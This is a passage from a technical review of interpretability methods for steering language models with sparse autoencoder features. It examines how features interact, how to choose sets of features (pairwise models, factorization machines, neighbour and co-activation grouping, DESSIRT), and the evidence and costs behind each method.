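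Even a clear difference could arise without an interaction, because three additive effects can do more damage together than any one of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also used only one member of the triple in each matched comparison, and another member might be more harmful on its own. Measuring the interaction would require steering with every subset of the triple at the same strength per feature, as in the pair term. Their data better support the conclusion that feature directions can cause damage that random directions of the same size do not. In Gemma, for example, the three features broke 58.3% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions.

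### Training for almost orthogonal features

If overlap does cause side effects, a dictionary with less of it should be easier to steer. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested this by adding a penalty to SAE training for the squared inner products between decoder directions. Their theory assumes that the model recovers the activation of feature $k$ by projecting onto $d_k$. Adding $\delta\,d_j$ then changes the recovered value by $\delta\,d_k^\top d_j$, and the total squared error over all other features is

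$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \ne j} (d_k^\top d_j)^2 .$$

This error cannot be close to zero in a large dictionary. The Welch bound implies that the sum averages at least $p/m - 1$ for $p$ features in $m$ dimensions. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, so the sum averages at least 27.4. With so many features, a typical cosine similarity of 0.02 is enough to reach that value. However, the SAE's encoder sets most of these small errors to zero, and Costa and Tolooshams found that an encoder can avoid reading along overlapping directions. The theory therefore probably overstates how much overlap matters in an ordinary SAE.

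Miller and colleagues trained SAEs at three levels of the penalty and one without it. They inserted each SAE after layer 13 and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K did not fall. To test steering, they found twelve features for male first names, switched off the feature for the name in a problem, and added the direction of another name's feature. In another example, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the right answer.

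Across 3,960 swaps of first names, the new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one, so the strictest penalty improved control of the intended change. To measure side effects, Miller and colleagues compared each solution with the unsteered one. The share of the original text that remained in order was 0.773 with the strictest penalty, 0.763 without one, and lower (0.746 and 0.730) with the two weaker penalties. A measure of how much the active features changed also improved slightly with the strictest penalty and worsened with the weaker ones. If less overlap steadily reduced side effects, the weaker penalties should have helped too.

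The test is also easy, since a character's name should not affect the arithmetic. Because the method fine-tunes the language model, the test does not show that a more orthogonal dictionary would improve steering in the original model.

### PolySAE's decoder terms for pairs and triples

The products of features that *PolySAE* adds to the decoder are terms for pairs and triples:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} a_i a_j a_k\, c_{ijk} .$$

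A "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can then produce a direction for "Starbucks" that differs from the sum of their own directions. The vectors $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ share a small set of underlying directions, so the extra terms add only about 3% to the parameter count in GPT-2. The strength of the pair terms was almost uncorrelated with how often two features were active together ($r = 0.06$), another sign that co-activation and interaction are separate properties.

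The paper reports that F1 improves by about 8% on average when a single feature has to classify texts. This test measures how well a feature detects a concept, not how well it controls the model's output. The average gain is 8.3 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and SAE type, but only 3.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In one Gemma combination, the score for classifying sentiment fell from 71.1 to 56.4.

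The researchers tested steering only in GPT-2. For each of 27 compound concepts, they added two feature directions, $d_i + d_j$, and checked the rank of a target word among the possible next tokens. PolySAE improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases compared with no steering, and it outperformed an ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. For example, combining "canada" and "oil" led to the target "Keystone" with PolySAE, but to the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil, with the ordinary SAE.

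The abstract says that the learned interaction directions steer the model, but the experiment did not use $b_{ij}$ or $c_{ijk}$. The experiment shows that PolySAE's ordinary directions can work better for these concepts, which the researchers chose from PolySAE's own interactions. The researchers also did not steer with $d_i$ and $d_j$ separately, so the results cannot show whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

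### Sparse connections between layers

Another way to change the dictionary is sparse-to-sparse training, which fits SAEs on both sides of a feed-forward layer so that few features on one side affect each feature on the other. The Jacobian SAEs from the previous section are trained this way, and their connections are nearly linear. This should limit interactions within that layer, but it doesn't show that steering with these features has fewer side effects on what the model writes.

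## Choosing sets of features

Suppose a user wants to steer with two of three features. Alone, features 1, 2 and 3 raise the output by 3, 2.5 and 1, respectively. Features 1 and 2 have largely overlapping effects, with a pair term of −2.5. Features 1 and 3 reinforce each other, with a pair term of +1, and features 2 and 3 do not interact.

| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Pair term | Joint effect |
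|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

Ranking features by their separate effects picks 1 and 2, which is the worst pair and does no better than feature 1 alone. The best pair is 1 and 3, which gives 5. If there is no three-way interaction, steering with all three features also gives 5, so adding feature 2 would make the edit larger without changing the output.

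A greedy search finds the right pair here. It starts with feature 1, then measures how much each remaining feature adds when feature 1 is already switched on. Feature 3 adds 2 and feature 2 adds nothing, so the search picks feature 3. The search fails when two features have no effect alone but a large effect together, because it would never pick either of them first.

### Selection with a fitted pairwise model

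A user can also choose a set with the pairwise model that Ma and colleagues fit to random combinations of features. The user fixes a steering strength for each shortlisted feature, fits the model as before, and predicts the output for every combination of interest. They then measure the combination with the highest prediction, preferably on new prompts. With 16 features, predicting all 65,536 combinations is almost instant because it does not require running the language model.

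An additive model, which has no pair terms, can still do better than a ranking by separate effects if it is fitted to random combinations of features. It gives each feature its average effect over all combinations of the others. In the example, these averages are 2.25 for feature 1, 1.25 for feature 2 and 1.5 for feature 3, so the model correctly picks features 1 and 3. If features 1 and 3 did not reinforce each other, the averages would be 1.75, 1.25 and 1, and the model would pick features 1 and 2, which give 3, although features 1 and 3 would give 4. Ma and colleagues compare the pairwise model with a fitted additive model, which is a stricter comparison than one with a ranking by separate effects.

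They use selection regret to measure how far the chosen combination falls short of the best one. Among the test combinations, they take the highest actual response, subtract the actual response of the combination that the model ranks first, and divide by the range of responses. In the removal experiments, average regret was 2.7% with the additive model and 0.5% with the pairwise model. The additive model's regret was higher on prompts with strong interactions. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.9% in the tenth of prompts with the lowest residuals to 4.7% in the tenth with the highest.

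A pairwise model is worth fitting only with enough measurements. When a model with 137 coefficients was fitted to 160 combinations, it ranked combinations better than the additive model in only 9 of 18 settings. It did so in 17 settings when fitted to 192 combinations and in all 18 when fitted to 224. This suggests a minimum of about 1.6 combinations per coefficient.

Measuring sets directly is a serious alternative to fitting a model when the shortlist is short. The best of 384 random combinations of 16 features will on average be in the top 0.3% of all 65,536, so a model is useful only if it finds a better combination. If the user wants at most three of the 16 features, there are just 696 possible sets, few enough to measure all of them. Random sampling that includes each feature with probability one half also produces very few sets that small, since the average set has eight features.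 A pairwise model has a clearer advantage when the user wants eight features out of 30, because there are 5.9 million possible sets but the model has only 466 coefficients.

### The MMLU-Pro steering test

Ma and colleagues also applied the pairwise model to steering. They took 16 features that CorrSteer had selected by correlation for MMLU-Pro in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the published strengths, which range from 0.34 to 1.12. Each feature acts at a different layer between 12 and 30. They steered with 1,024 random combinations on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of the benchmark's 14 subjects, and recorded the accuracy of each combination, which took about 1.4 million runs. They fitted the models on half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

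| Questions | Rank fidelity, additive / pairwise | Residual, additive / pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 | 0.5874 / 0.7790 | 0.6424 / 0.3891 |
| Chemistry | 0.317 / 0.713 | 0.918 / 0.565 |
| Engineering | 0.873 / 0.869 | 0.224 / 0.187 |
| Mathematics | 0.624 / 0.599 | 0.615 / 0.654 |
| Law | 0.506 / 0.416 | 0.769 / 0.928 |

Pair terms improved the ranking a lot over all questions together, reducing the ordering error from 0.1444 to 0.0606. Within single subjects, they improved rank fidelity in ten cases and reduced it in four. Fitting error may explain the losses. According to the formula in the section on interactions, fitting error with 512 combinations should inflate the pairwise residual by a factor of 1.37 and the additive residual by 1.03. Dividing the residuals for law by these factors gives 0.68 for the pairwise model and 0.74 for the additive model, so pairs may matter in law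 too, even though the fit was too noisy to benefit from them.

The pairwise model leaves 39% of the variation over all questions unexplained, or perhaps 28% after correcting for fitting error. In the removal experiments, even the additive model usually left less than 10%. One likely reason is that each question is scored as right or wrong, so an edit changes the accuracy only when it pushes some question across the threshold between the two. These sudden changes can look like interactions among many features. Another possible reason is that the features act at 16 different layers, so the effect of each edit passes through later layers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

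The experiment also tests how well each model predicts accuracy, not how well it works for selecting combinations. Ma and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the combination that each model ranks highest, or how much accuracy varied between combinations. If the best and worst combinations differ by only a point or two, a better ranking has little practical value. The fitting and test combinations also used the same 1,400 questions, so the result does not show that a selected combination would work on new questions.

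According to the paper's abstract, feature combinations chosen with pairwise models gave the correct answer a higher probability and stayed closer to the original response than those chosen with additive models on five challenging benchmarks. But the paper does not name the benchmarks or give any figures, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement was. For now, the claim justifies little more than trying the method.

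### Factorization machines for longer shortlists

The number of pair terms grows with the square of the number of features. A shortlist of 100 features has 4,950 pairs. At 1.6 combinations per coefficient, the fit would need about 8,100 combinations, each tested on many prompts.

A factorization machine reduces this number by assuming that the pair terms follow a pattern. It gives every feature $i$ a short vector $v_i$ with $k$ numbers and uses the inner product of two vectors as their pair term:

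$$\hat g(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i^\top v_j)\, x_i x_j ,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the set includes feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. With 100 features and $k = 5$, the model has 601 parameters instead of 5,051. It can also predict the pair term of two features that never occurred together in the sample, because it learns their vectors from their combinations with other features. With 16 features the saving is small, at 97 parameters instead of 137.

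*Surrogate modeling via factorization machine and Ising model* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses these models to predict the effects of cancer drug combinations. It also describes a way to find good combinations, in which one fits the model to an initial sample, measures the combination with the best prediction, adds the result to the sample and refits, repeating until the best combination stops changing. No known method quickly guarantees finding the best set for a large pairwise model, so with 100 features one would probably use a greedy search with swaps.

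The standard form needs long vectors to describe large groups of SAE features that are all redundant with one another. A single number per feature can describe a group in which every pair reinforces each other equally, because all the numbers can be the same. But three redundant features already need more than one number each, since three numbers cannot all have negative products with one another. A group of $m$ features with the same negative pair term needs vectors with at least $m - 1$ numbers. Feature splitting may well produce such groups. Giving each of the $k$ dimensions its own positive or negative weight solves the problem, because one negatively weighted dimension can then describe the whole group.

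None of the SAE studies discussed here fits a factorization machine, so it is unknown whether a small $k$ is enough to model the pair terms of real features.

### Adding similar features

The other published approaches mostly avoid measuring interactions. They group features, or assign weights to them, using quantities that take much less compute. One of them starts from feature splitting. If a dictionary spreads a concept over several features, an association score may rank some of them highly and miss the rest. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recover the missing ones by their decoder directions. To choose $k$ features, the method does the following:

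1. Rank all features with an existing association score and keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
2. Take the highest-ranked feature in the pool as a core feature, and add the features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it.
3. Continue down the ranking until the set contains $k$ features.
4. Multiply each added neighbour's strength by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

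The sets are large, and the search for a good $k$ covered values from 100 to 1,500. Liu and colleagues tested four association scores on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using three tasks: following a supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in training, making text more positive, and making text less toxic.

Adding neighbours raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons. Most gains were small, with a mean of 1.4 percentage points, and 17 of the 24 were significant at the lenient 10% level. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 success rates rose, and the average change across all 12 was a gain of about one point.

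The largest gain, from 80.80% to 85.30%, was for less toxic text in Llama with features chosen by the difference of means, though the paper's text credits it to a different score. The success rate is hard to trust in this setting. Liu and colleagues note that using more features from this ranking made the model collapse into meaningless text, which the toxicity measure counted as a success. They therefore used only 100 features here, and their measure of fluency stayed about the same when they added neighbours.

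A control experiment gives better evidence that similarity matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the same pool in Gemma 2 2B, the success rate for less toxic text fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the association score. However, similar directions add up to a longer vector than unrelated ones, and the paper does not report matching the total size of the edits. The neighbours may therefore have helped partly by changing the size of the edit.

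The paper's examples also raise doubts about the weights in step 4. For a core feature about anger, the neighbours concern profanity and strong negative emotions, with cosine similarities of 0.20 and 0.19. For another core feature, about differing values in relationships, the neighbours concern women's health at work and programming errors, with similarities of 0.54 and 0.44. The neighbours that seem irrelevant to toxicity therefore keep more than twice as much of their strength as the relevant ones.

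This method does not measure interactions, so it could make the mistake from the opening example by choosing features 1 and 2 if their directions were similar. Adding similar features makes sense if each contributes something the others lack, but similarity alone cannot show this.

### Groups of features that are active together

Activations can also define the groups. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, look for groups that represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". For each prompt, they proceed in four steps:

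1. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B, keep the features that are among the five most active at any token.
2. Connect two features in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text.
4. Treat each set of connected features as a component, ablate it as a whole and measure how much the next-token distribution changes.

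Usually only two or three components had a large effect. The components for countries were nearly the same from one prompt to another, so Deng and colleagues kept the features that appeared every time. To steer the model, they ablated the component for one concept in the prompt and amplified the component for another concept. When asked for the capital of China, the model answered "Abuja" if they swapped the China component for the Nigeria component, and "Chinese" if they swapped the capital component for the language component. If they swapped both, it answered "English", the official language of Nigeria.

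The success rates for three sets of prompts are averages over the concepts and relations in each:

| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, changing both succeeds about as often as it would if the two changes succeeded independently ($0.96 \times 0.93 = 0.89$). For translation, changing both succeeds less often than independence would predict ($0.75 \times 0.98 = 0.74$), so the two edits may interfere with each other. This comparison is rough because a success rate does not measure how close the failures came.

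Verb transformation worked much less well on average, and its results differed even more from one target to another. Steering towards "give the first letter" succeeded in 81% of cases, but steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never succeeded.

A correlation within a single short prompt is a weak reason to group features. If "China" appears at one token, all features active only at that token will correlate almost perfectly with each other, whatever they represent. This may explain why some components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland. The ablation in step 4 is a useful check, but it tests the whole component, so irrelevant features can remain. For the country task, Deng and colleagues also chose components by how ablation changed the model's top predictions. For the other two tasks, they combined several components. The edits replace each layer's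 activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which adds the SAE's errors to the effect.

Ablating a group of features together helps with redundancy but does not measure how those features interact, and neither does co-activation.

### Learning the effects of an edit

SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), the 2024 method mentioned earlier, handles side effects instead of redundancy. It learns a linear map from steering vectors to changes in SAE features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) describes this map as independent of the target, so one map can serve many steering goals. FGAA, a 2025 method, combines the SAE-TS approach with task-specific directions computed from contrasting datasets.

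Because the map is linear, it predicts that the effect of two edits together is the sum of their separate effects. If $M$ is the map, then

$$M(v_1 + v_2) = M v_1 + M v_2 .$$

Such a method can account for a feature's effects on many other features and choose edits whose side effects cancel, but it cannot represent an interaction. Ignoring interactions is reasonable for weak edits but may become a poor simplification at high steering strengths. For the opening example, such a map would contain the features' separate effects of 3, 2.5 and 1, and the predicted best pair would again be features 1 and 2.

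### Weighting features by information

Morise's own method, DESSIRT, chooses features and their strengths together. It describes a dataset by the probability $p_i$ that each feature is active, and measures how easily someone could tell two datasets apart from these probabilities. For feature $i$ and datasets $A$ and $B$, the measure is

$$j_i = H_b\!\left(\frac{p_{A,i} + p_{B,i}}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H_b(p_{A,i}) - \tfrac12 H_b(p_{B,i}),$$

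where $H_b(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If a feature is active on 50% of one dataset and 10% of the other, then $j_i$ is about 0.15 bits. If it is equally common in both, $j_i$ is zero. The total $J$ adds up these values over all features.

Steering should make the model's activations resemble a target dataset, so DESSIRT looks for an edit that reduces $J$. To predict the effect of an edit, it decodes the edit into the model's activation space, encodes the result with the same SAE and estimates how the activation probabilities would change. For strengths $z_i$, this gives

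$$J \approx J_0 + \sum_i t_i z_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, z_i z_j .$$

$t_i$ and $Q_{ij}$ depend only on the SAE's weights and the recorded activation probabilities, so computing them requires no steered runs. The method adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that reduces $J$ most when the strengths of the features already chosen are also readjusted. It skips a feature if the predicted shift away from general text exceeds a set limit.

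The $Q_{ij}$ terms make the method less likely to choose two features with the same effect. Suppose two features each have $t_i = -1$ and $Q_{ii} = 1$. Choosing either one reduces $J$ by 0.5. If $Q_{12} = 0$, adding the second reduces $J$ by another 0.5, but if $Q_{12} = 0.8$, it reduces $J$ by only 0.06. Liu and colleagues add similar features, while DESSIRT tends to leave them out if their predicted effects overlap.

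$Q_{ij}$ is a pair term for activation probabilities predicted inside the SAE, so it leaves out the layers after the edit, which produce the interactions that Ma and colleagues measure. Morise found some support for leaving them out in Llama 3.1 8B. After an edit at layer 16, the divergence from the target dataset in layers 20 to 31 followed a roughly parabolic curve as the edit's strength varied, with its lowest point at a similar strength. This shows that some of the predicted effect persists in later layers, but it doesn't show that the pair terms are correct.

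In the main experiment, the model had to write questions about 200 topics while being steered toward one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Another language model judged the results. The table shows the average share of questions of the intended kind in Gemma 2 9B. The baseline ranks features by their difference of means divided by the standard deviation.

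| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| DESSIRT | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| Baseline | 85.8% | 88.4% |

Prompting for the intended kind scored 82.0%, but only 25.5% on questions about scope. DESSIRT's advantage over the baseline is negligible at layer 20. At layer 31, most of the advantage also comes from questions about scope, where DESSIRT scored 92.5% and the baseline 59.5%. Without these questions, DESSIRT averages 94.9% and the baseline 93.2%.

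Morise reports each method's best result over a range of strengths, and for DESSIRT also over two values of the limit on unwanted shifts, which gave DESSIRT more chances to do well. The best settings were chosen using the same 200 topics as the reported scores.

A second experiment, on making Llama's answers to jailbreak prompts safer, used a version of the method without the pair terms. Six of the ten most influential features selected were active on phrases such as "It's important" or "Thank you for sharing", which have no obvious link to safety. Many of the selected features were about equally common in harmful and harmless answers, so the method can find features that comparing frequencies would miss.

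### A combined procedure and its cost

The procedure below combines methods from the studies to screen a whole dictionary, and measures interactions only at the end. The combination is unpublished, and the complete sequence is untested. It assumes a dictionary of 16,384 features at one layer and an output that can be measured in a single run, such as the log-odds of a chosen token.

1. **Shortlist.** Set aside 100 prompts for selection and 100 for the final test. Record activations on the selection prompts and keep the features with a strong association with the outcome.
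2. **Rank by attribution.** One backward pass per prompt gives the attribution of every feature in the dictionary. Rank the shortlist by attribution, add any feature outside it with a high attribution, and keep 200.
3. **Intervene at the intended strength.** Steer with each of the 200 features in both directions, at three strengths around the one intended for use, on 20 of the prompts. Keep the 16 features, each with one direction and strength, that move the output most without damaging the text or unrelated outputs.
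4. **Fit pairs.** Steer with 384 random combinations of the 16 features on all 100 selection prompts, and average the output over prompts. Fit additive and pairwise models to 256 combinations and compare them on the other 128. Then choose the set with the best prediction among those of an acceptable size.
5. **Test on new prompts.** Compare the chosen set with 99 random sets of features, scaled to the same total edit size. Also test three simpler choices: the best combination already measured, the features with the largest separate effects, and the best single feature at the same total size.

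| Part of the procedure | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Activations and gradients (steps 1 and 2) | 200 |
| Single features (step 3) | 24,000 |
| Combinations (step 4) | 38,400 |
| Final test, including unsteered runs (step 5) | 10,400 |
| Total | 73,000 |

At one hundred runs per second, this takes about 12 minutes, while testing every pair in the dictionary once would take over two weeks. If each run has to generate 128 tokens, the procedure takes roughly 26 hours, not counting the judge's time.

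If the chosen set were no better than a random one, it would beat all 99 random sets in step 5 only 1% of the time. The new prompts are just as important, because the highest of 65,536 predictions will usually be too high. Comparing the chosen set with the three simpler choices shows whether the pairwise fit justified its 38,400 runs. If the best combination already measured does equally well, the user can skip the pair terms next time.

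The fit applies only to the strengths used in step 4. Interactions grow with strength, so a user who later doubles every strength needs new measurements. A high residual on the 128 test combinations, like the one in the MMLU-Pro experiment, means the predictions are too unreliable to choose a set without measuring several of the best candidates.

The procedure can still miss two features that work only as a pair, because neither looks useful in steps 2 and 3. Repeating step 3 with the best feature already switched on, at one strength and in one direction, would take another 4,000 runs and find features that work only in combination with it. Similar or co-active features are worth adding to the shortlist of 16 even if their separate effects are small, since the pairwise fit will show whether they contribute. The procedure would still miss a pair if both features are inactive, unrelated to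 the rest of the list and useless alone.
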